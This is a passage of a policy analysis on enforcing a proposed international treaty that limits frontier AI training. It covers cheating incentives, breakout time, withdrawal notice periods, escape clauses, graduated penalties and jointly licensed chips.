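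Cheating is never worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is high enough. The formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*V*, where *V* is the value of winning, so the threshold is one in three when *V* is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/*V*, but this matches their own inequality only when *V* is 2.

#### Detection speed and head starts

The first cheater's chance of winning depends mainly on how long it can race alone. Suppose, for illustration, that two equal rivals each have a 50 per cent chance of winning an open race, and that each month of undetected cheating adds four percentage points to the cheater's chance. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile once it can go undetected for six months. If winning is worth 2, about six weeks is enough.

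Inspectors have less time to detect secret work by a state that already leads. A state with a 65 per cent chance of winning an open race would pass the threshold after little more than two months of secret work, while its weaker rival, starting from 35 per cent, would need almost ten. Inspectors therefore have to be quick enough to catch the leader, even if the other members worry more about the state that is behind.

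Time spent arguing also gives the cheater more time, because the rival remains bound until it decides to respond. If inspectors find a secret run after two months and the parties then dispute the evidence for five, the cheater has had seven months, one more than it needed in the first example. In the invented dispute, the five-day deadline for an explanation would achieve little if the Council then spent half a year failing to agree.

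A head start also affects whether a state joins. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the others offered concessions that made membership worth more than 1.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer such concessions.

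#### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that assuming defeat is as bad as catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is. A government would probably rather lose to a rival than see AI destroy both countries. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example falls from 74 to about 68 per cent.

The model also leaves out sanctions and military strikes, so the only penalty for cheating is that the rival starts racing too. Protective actions could reduce a cheater's chance of winning, if the other side was willing to use them against a nuclear power. On the other hand, the model assumes that an agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects cheating. Real governments might let a small violation pass, or try to rebuild trust through more intrusive inspections of the violator. Aarne and Petrie think recovery is possible if the cheater has not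 gained too large a lead, but they warn that finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

A collapse could be sudden, because an agreement that only monitors chips leaves each state with large numbers of them that it can use without restriction as soon as the limits end. This makes a race more dangerous, but the danger also gives each state a stronger reason not to start one.

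### What differs from older arms control

The history of naval and nuclear treaties is only a partial guide, because several features of AI would change how members respond to a violation. Some would make it easier to stand firm, while others would make it harder or leave members less time to decide.

#### Short breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state that abandons the limits needs to gain a dangerous advantage. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon almost four years after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. An AI power that kept its chips could move much faster because it would not have to build new factories first. A site with 100,000 H100s running at half their maximum speed would pass the draft's upper limit in under six hours and reach a hundred times that limit in a little over three weeks. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take.

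A short breakout time raises the risks of both accommodation and a firm stand, because it makes tolerating a violation and driving the violator out more dangerous. The clearest effect is on timing, since members have to respond early, while the violation is small and the evidence is probably weak. A state that fears being left behind also has reason to leave at the first sign that others might.

Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their AI chips and the factories that make them, in which case a state that broke out of the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing models. They are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce it could make up for the shorter warning other states would have of a breakout.

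Research could shorten breakout time further. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for the three years between review conferences, a training run at the upper limit could produce a system as capable as one that would originally have needed 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs, but research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

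#### Twelve months' notice

The evaluation organisation METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during the draft's notice period. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so a tenfold increase would mean tasks of nearly seven working weeks.

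In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, growth over a year would be about eightfold to thirteenfold. The task lengths were less certain, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had tested stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

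This trend describes companies developing AI without treaty limits. A withdrawing state that obeyed the draft would not progress at that rate, because it would remain bound for the full year and would be giving up its chips. If it ignored those duties, the other states would be bound by the limits while it might be advancing at something like the unrestricted rate, though a single country working partly in secret would probably be slower than today's whole industry.

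A long notice period therefore protects the other parties only if inspectors can confirm that the withdrawing state is not advancing its AI. Without inspections, the notice period could give that state a year's lead. The Vienna Convention's procedure for settling disputes over withdrawal can take more than two years, which at METR's rate would mean about hundredfold growth.

#### A concentrated chip supply

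Enforcing states would have unusually strong leverage because a few governments could cut off a violator's supply of AI chips by themselves. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines TSMC uses. This concentration makes a firm stand more credible than it was against Japan in 1933.

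However, a supply ban doesn't affect chips the violator already has, so it would hurt a state's long-term prospects more than it would hinder an immediate breakout. The United States can also threaten China's supply far more easily than China can threaten America's, because the three companies are based in the United States and in places with close American ties. China might see a treaty that depended on such threats as a way to preserve American dominance, and the threats would become less effective as China learned to make advanced chips itself.

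Taiwan adds a legal complication because China claims it and would not accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the NPT, where it is not a party but accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

#### Ambiguous evidence

Inspectors could count warships and tanks, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving millions of users, because both contain the same chips and use a lot of power. Evidence of forbidden research is even harder to get. To find it, the draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and asylum for people who report violations.

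The number of people to watch is at least manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps hundreds of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Better verification methods would narrow the disputes but probably not end them, because the accused state and its allies would have reason to challenge any finding that required interpretation. When the evidence is ambiguous, reluctant states have a respectable reason to delay or to accommodate the accused state. A nervous government, however, could overreact and treat a misreported workload as the start of an AI race.

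#### Private developers

Older arms treaties mainly restrained armies and navies, but private companies own most AI chips and employ most AI researchers, so a government could be in breach without knowing it. This strengthens the managerial school's case for asking questions before punishing. It also gives an accused government a way to back down, since it can blame a company and prosecute its managers.

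But a government could also secretly encourage a company to break the rules and then blame the company. The draft tries to prevent this by making each party responsible for all training on its territory and requiring it to punish forbidden research. The United States set a precedent when it passed a law in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons treaty to American industry. Chemical weapons were never a major source of profit for those firms, however, whereas a cap on AI would restrict the main business of some very large companies. They would have the money and the motive to lobby for withdrawal.

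#### Two indispensable powers

The Chemical Weapons Convention could have survived losing Syria, but an AI treaty would probably not survive losing the United States or China, and neither country could easily enforce it against the other. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped developing advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

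These estimates imply that the treaty could survive a smaller party's departure, provided the two powers acted together to stop that party from racing to build advanced AI. They would have time to cut off its chip supply and negotiate. If either power left, the other would have a few months to decide whether to keep its own limits.

This encourages strict treatment of weak states and leniency towards the two strong ones, which the other parties would resent. It also makes a dispute over a smaller state most dangerous when one of the two powers protects that state, because the dispute then becomes a test of whether the two powers still intend to restrain each other.

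### Objections to the draft

The simplest objection to the treaty is that no government would sign it. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist today. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or near miss could change leaders' minds. The drafters also describe a gradual route, starting with declarations and a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two powers would then open secure channels, warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods together before accepting any limits.

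The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. But neither government has committed to the later steps, and a channel for reporting accidents does not require either to slow down.

#### Would China comply?

One reason to doubt Chinese compliance is that China's regulators are not independent of the government and the ruling party. Local officials may also protect AI companies that bring growth and prestige. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The national government's interests might also change, because China would lose less by breaking the treaty once it could make enough advanced chips at home.

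Scher and colleagues' proposal would let the United States check China's compliance without having to trust Chinese regulators. American inspectors would have to approve each run above the lower limit in person, both countries would keep using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. There is some precedent for foreign inspection in China, where authorities already work with IAEA inspectors at civilian nuclear sites.

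This answer covers how to find a violation but not what happens afterward. Either China or the United States could veto any Council decision against itself. China has its own reasons to doubt the United States, since American companies have great political influence and the country has left several agreements within a decade. The drafters expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they insist on finding existing chips instead of relying on governments to declare them.

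#### Would harsh exit terms keep states out?

The draft gives states a legal right to leave, but a state could use it only by surrendering its AI industry. A government might hesitate to join on those terms. Research on exit clauses supports this worry, since states that fear being outvoted tend to demand a way out before they join an organisation.

The drafters reply that staying out would be worse. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate large clusters of AI chips, and non-members would face export bans and possibly protective actions. A state would therefore have to choose between using existing AI models under supervision and having no large-scale AI. Scher and colleagues also think the agreement needs barriers to exit because other states might follow the first to leave. They point out that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it withdrew from the NPT.

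The reply works for a medium-sized country facing a coalition that already controls the chip supply. It works less well for the first two members, because no coalition would exist to threaten them and each would be giving the other a claim on its most valuable industry. The surrender clause is also hardest to enforce against these two, because nobody could take chips from a nuclear power that refused to hand them over.

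#### Would protective actions start a war?

The draft's most alarming feature is the authority to bomb data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that states would attack even without this authority if they thought their survival was at stake, and that including it in the agreement strengthens deterrence and allows the agreement to limit its use. The precedents they cite include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran.

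None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons. Inspectors could also lose track of copies of a model after an attack on a data centre, as they did with Iran's uranium. The written limits might restrain a state that wanted to appear lawful, but the promise not to retaliate would probably fail if the victim or a powerful ally thought the evidence was false.

#### Is a 10 per cent risk enough?

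Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to act. But in Aarne and Petrie's model, a leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would still slightly prefer to race at that level of risk, because the model treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival.

Suppose instead that the leader values extinction at −1, as far below defeat as cooperation is above it. The expected value of racing then falls from 1.08 to 0.98, just below the value of cooperating, so the leader joins the treaty. Two governments that accept the same estimate of the danger could therefore still disagree about the treaty if they differ on how much worse extinction would be than a rival's victory.

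## Treaty terms meant to keep members in while rules are enforced

Drafters can make a treaty slow or expensive to leave, but those terms may discourage states from joining. Helfer describes the trade-off in *Exiting Treaties*. If leaving is easy, some states will quit whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and the rest will invest less in a treaty that may not last. But if leaving is too hard, cautious states may never sign, and members may break the rules once compliance is more burdensome than they expected.

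### Notice periods

Besides a notice period, some treaties set a waiting period, often of several years, before any member may leave.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, compared withdrawal terms in 86 agreements. Notice periods tended to be longer in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each member can gain by cheating while the others comply. Waiting periods tended to be longer in treaties where a government might later regret a promise that suits it today. The comparison shows which periods drafters choose, but not whether longer ones keep members in.

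Long notice periods for withdrawal do not seem to deter states from signing treaties, at least environmental ones. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly between 2004 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. One explanation is that long notice also protects a state against sudden departures by others. But a government held to AI limits for an extra year could lose a technological lead, while it usually loses little by staying that long in an environmental treaty.

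A required delay before exit can also outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced the American exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but the agreement's three-year wait and one-year notice period postponed it until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to a candidate who had promised to rejoin (Huikuri 2023). Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that South Africa and the Gambia both cancelled their notices to leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court had ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the Gambia had a new president. In both countries, the notice period left time for domestic politics to reverse the decision.

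| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | The state must name extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | No exit before the end of 1936 |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | The state must cite extraordinary events |
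| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | The state must give up its chips |

#### Four months or twelve

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined but some less capable states have not, and that one of these outsiders then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The notice period must be short enough for members to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead.

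Finke chose a withdrawal notice period of about four months, the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The fastest plan for one drawing a gigawatt of power allows twelve months. Most of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample required longer notice than Finke's four months, which falls at the 28th percentile.

Suppose a member gives notice of withdrawal on the day an outsider starts building a data centre that takes four months to complete. If the notice period is four months, both can start training at the same time. If it is twelve months, the member stays bound by the treaty for eight months after the outsider's data centre opens.

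In an enforcement dispute, however, the danger comes from the member that wants to leave, so the others benefit from a longer notice period. The United States cancelled its withdrawal from the Universal Postal Union after a settlement that took eleven months to reach. Under a four-month rule, it would have left well before the settlement. Three months were enough for North Korea to suspend its first withdrawal from the NPT, though not to resolve the underlying dispute.

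Finke acknowledges that the case for four months weakens if members can monitor chips well enough to predict or prevent an outsider's progress. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Members could also respond to an outsider without any member having to leave, by jointly raising the limit for everyone, as the naval powers did in 1938.

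A treaty could use both periods, with four months if the technical inspectors confirm that an outsider is catching up and twelve months otherwise. An accused state would have an incentive to invent an outside threat, so it should not decide which period applies.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a member temporarily suspend some of its obligations without leaving the treaty or violating it. Such clauses are common in trade agreements. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why governments want them and why a government that uses one must give something up in return.

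In one model of trade agreements with an escape clause, two countries first negotiate the penalty for using the clause, then set their trade barriers in each period. An economic or political shock can put either government under unexpected pressure to protect an industry. Under enough pressure, a government would break an agreement that had no escape clause. When the agreement has one, the government accepts the agreed penalty, protects the industry for a while and then returns to compliance. The other country tolerates this because it may need the clause later.

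Suppose staying in a treaty is worth 7 to a state, and breaking its limits for a year is worth 2 in normal times and 9 in a crisis. Without an escape clause, the state stays in normal times but leaves in a crisis, because 9 is more than 7.

| Price of escaping | In a normal year | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes, because the gain of 2 exceeds the price | Escapes and returns |
| 5 | Complies | Escapes and returns |
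| 8 | Complies | Leaves, because the price exceeds the 7 it would lose by leaving |

Any price between 2 and 7 works in this example. A lower one makes the limits meaningless, and a higher one makes the clause useless.

Escape clauses may also make a treaty easier to negotiate. In Fearon's model, states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that states have less reason to hold out if an escape clause will let them adjust the terms later.

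The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade agreement of the postwar decades, shows how the conditions for using an escape clause can lapse in practice. A state that used the agreement's escape clause was supposed to compensate the countries it harmed or accept retaliation. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that members used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation came to play only a trivial role. Members increasingly relied on exceptions that a state had to justify with evidence, which others could challenge.

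Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights during an emergency. Helfer describes research finding that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to do this, and that their governments generally stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Another study found that autocracies, but not democracies, increased their violations during declared emergencies. An escape clause therefore depends partly on domestic institutions that can hold a government to its terms.

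The American–Soviet agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks had no such clause, and one would be poorly suited to a cap on AI training. A country can remove an emergency tariff when the emergency ends, but it would still know how to build whatever it had trained during a year outside the limits. A clause could more safely cover reversible lapses, such as late declarations or a temporary interruption of inspections after an earthquake. If inspections are interrupted, the chips should still stay switched off until inspectors return.

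### Fixed terms and conditions for relaxing the limits

A government may accept strict limits more readily if they will expire or loosen. The New START nuclear agreement between the United States and Russia had a ten-year term, which the two countries extended once, by five years. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, and the agreement has since expired.

Finke considers an expiry date easy to verify and familiar to governments, but warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing for a race to expand. They could acquire land, power and chips without exceeding the training cap, so the members might have to restrict those preparations too. The date would also give companies and other interest groups an obvious moment to lobby against renewal.

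Enforcement weakens as a treaty's expiry date approaches. A state caught cheating six months before expiry risks losing only six months of cooperation, unless the other members can credibly threaten not to renew. But refusing to renew would also free the violator from the treaty's limits.

The alternative is to relax the limits when something specific has happened. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed, which cover nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, names a condition that would end it for everyone. Finke therefore proposes four criteria for judging possible conditions:

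- Accuracy: the condition reflects whether AI development has really become safe enough, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: states keep enough freedom to change course if their own assessment changes.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

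The list follows the order of importance Finke suggests. Finke's grades are qualitative judgements rather than measurements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
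| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to withstand the effects of AI, gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke gives the example of an AI system whose developers paid testers to make it produce harmful output. In 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition for relaxing limits would have relaxed them too soon.

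Some conditions for lifting the limits would reward sabotage. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents. If a condition required a particular country to join a global project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply from the start, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties had accepted no conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the limits for two more years or let them end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before agreeing on restrictions.

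Under this plan, if extension needs everyone's consent, an accused state could free itself from the limits by refusing to extend the agreement, without giving notice or admitting to a violation. Finke suggests that a designated subset of members could approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely. The members could also agree that the limits would continue until a large majority voted to end them. Governments would find that harder to accept, since they might remain bound by limits they had expected to expire.

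### Penalties agreed in advance

Many security treaties have no provisions for punishment. Koremenos (2014) argues that states may omit them deliberately, to keep their flexibility or to accommodate very different members, while everyone understands that punishment remains possible. The NPT is the main example. But if an unwritten threat depends on a coalition, its members may have different understandings of what the threat was.

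A written schedule of penalties lets members agree on the size of a punishment before they know who will face it. Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lists four possible responses to a violation: more monitoring or restrictions, the surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, and a recommendation that members take protective actions. The list does not specify which response applies to which violation, so the Executive Council would have to negotiate the penalty each time.

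A graduated schedule could start with a response mild enough for nearly every member to support and become harsher if the violation continued. A mild first response suits cases where a government did not know what a company on its territory was doing, and it is easier to correct if inspectors have made a mistake.

The main danger of imposing penalties in steps is delay. If a schedule has four steps and the accused state gets 45 days to respond to each, the last penalty arrives after six months. In the earlier example of two equal rivals, that was long enough to make cheating worthwhile. If a penalty is mild and does not stop the suspected activity, the state may accept it and carry on. The first step should therefore stop the activity, for instance by shutting down the data centre while inspectors investigate. Reprimands and sanctions can follow more slowly.

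The members can also agree that a penalty will apply unless they vote to prevent it. The procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 worked this way. The dispute rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are similar, since a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, rejects it. But governments can still obstruct an automatic process. By December 2019, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that it could no longer hear cases. A losing state could then stall a ruling by filing an appeal that no one could hear.

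#### Suspending rights instead of expelling the state

Expelling a violator frees it from the rules it broke. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, which ended any obligations the Soviet Union still had under the League's Covenant. The war continued, and Finland had to give up territory the following spring.

A treaty's members can penalise a state by suspending its rights while keeping its obligations in place, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's members did with Syria. In an AI treaty, the members could take away the accused state's votes, its seat on governing bodies or its access to shared technology. They should keep inspecting the state, since inspections protect everyone else.

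Suspending a member's rights has little effect on a government that does not value them. It can also cause the departure it was meant to avoid, as it may have done with Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. The other members can reduce this risk by stating exactly what the suspended state must do to regain its rights.

#### Separating the finding from the punishment

Governments that oppose sanctions have a reason to dispute the evidence, because accepting it would put pressure on them to act. If independent inspectors can publish a finding by themselves, those governments can accept the facts while still opposing a particular punishment.

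The draft by Scher and colleagues only partly separates the finding from the penalty, since either the United States or China could block either one. The two countries would also assess the evidence separately, so they could issue contradictory official accounts of the same event.

A public finding can also make inspectors look like part of a military campaign, as happened when Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA board voted to find Iran in non-compliance. An AI treaty could require a short pause between a finding and any use of force, during which the accused state would have to keep its chips switched off. But a state that believed an attack or a breakthrough was imminent might ignore the pause.

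### Making departure expensive

Some treaties continue to impose certain obligations on members after they leave. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments in energy for 20 years after a state leaves, as Huikuri notes. An AI treaty could similarly require a departing state to keep allowing inspections of any chips it acquired as a member. But investors can take a government to arbitration and try to seize its assets abroad, while inspectors have no comparable way to get into a data centre that a state has closed to them.

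*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, suggests that exit clauses could impose special penalties on powerful members, whose departure does the most damage, and balance them with privileges such as special veto rights. In an AI treaty, such penalties would make the two leading powers less likely to leave, but the veto rights would make it harder to punish them for breaking the rules.

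#### Jointly licensed chips

Physical controls could penalise a state for leaving, even if it did not cooperate. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor would block forbidden computations, and changing what it allowed would require new rules signed by all or most of the participating states. The chips could also need a regularly renewed operating licence, so each group of states could disable much of the other's computing power by withholding approval.

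A state that quit would keep its chips but could not simply remove the restrictions on them. To escape the restrictions, it would have to make new chips without the extra processor, which would take time and give the other members a chance to react. Governments could slow production further by dividing the supply chain so that no country or alliance could make advanced chips alone.

A serious weakness of this arrangement is that if one side secretly defeats the controls, the other might remain restricted even after discovering the cheating. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such controls unacceptable to important states.

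States would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build one of two processors, and that a chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Inspectors could also sample chips at the factory. If they thoroughly tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

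Even if the hardware works as designed, licence holders could abuse their power over it. During a trade dispute, a government might withhold its approval and shut down computers that hospitals and banks rely on. The risk depends on how many holders must act together.

Suppose five states hold licences for a sixth state's chips. After a real violation, each has a 60 per cent chance of withholding its licence. In a year without one, each has a 5 per cent chance of withholding it for some improper reason. If they decide independently, the results are:

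| Holders needed to shut down the chips | Chance of shutdown after a real violation | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 23% |
| Two | 91% | 2% |
| Three | 68% | 0.1% |
| Four | 34% | Less than 0.01% |

Requiring two licence holders instead of one removes most of the risk of abuse and weakens enforcement only slightly. But allies do not decide independently, so two licences held by close partners may offer little more protection than one.

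#### Infrastructure in third countries

Members could also place some of their large data centres in countries outside the main rivalry. If a member left or broke the limits, the host government would cut power to that member's data centres, and the member would lose access to a valuable asset.

Such collateral works best when it is worth much more to its owner than to the country holding it. Unlocked AI chips are poor collateral because the host could seize and use them. Licensed chips would be less tempting to seize, since they would not run without the other members' approval. The host would still be vulnerable to bribery, threats and military attack, and companies would worry about the security of their models.

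Placing most of a country's chips abroad would weaken it in a long race but would not prevent a violation. A state with only 10,000 H100s at home, running at half their maximum speed, could pass the draft's upper training limit in less than two and a half days. The countries with the most chips would have the most to lose from this arrangement and might refuse to join. Smaller states might be more willing to join if they could host some of the infrastructure.

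### When the enforcing states disagree

When the members cannot reach a decision, some of these terms take effect anyway, while others do nothing or even help the accused state.

| Device | Effect if the enforcing states are divided |
|---|---|
| Notice period | Still delays a lawful exit, though the members may waste the time arguing |
| Escape clause with a fixed price | Still works if nobody has to approve its use |
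| Fixed term that needs consensus to renew | The limits expire |
| Penalties chosen case by case | The accused state probably escapes punishment |
| Automatic penalties | Apply unless enough members vote to stop them |
| Suspension of rights | Possible by majority vote, but not by consensus |
| Findings published by inspectors | Still stand, and each government can act on them |
| Licensed chips | Depends on how many holders must withhold approval |
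| Infrastructure abroad | The host can act alone, unless it needs the members' permission |

Rules that take effect without a new decision help most when members are divided. But those rules also apply when inspectors are wrong. If inspectors check 200 sites every month and wrongly report a violation once in 1,000 checks, they will raise two or three false alarms a year. Automatic responses should therefore be easy to reverse, such as pausing a data centre or adding inspectors. Sanctions and the loss of hardware are better left to a vote, even though divided members may never agree to them.

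The United States and China would probably accept automatic penalties for other countries more readily than for themselves. Each would need a way to restrain the other without needing a majority. Licensed chips could provide one, but only if either country could withhold approval on its own. Each would then have to trust the other not to switch off its data centres during an unrelated crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan.
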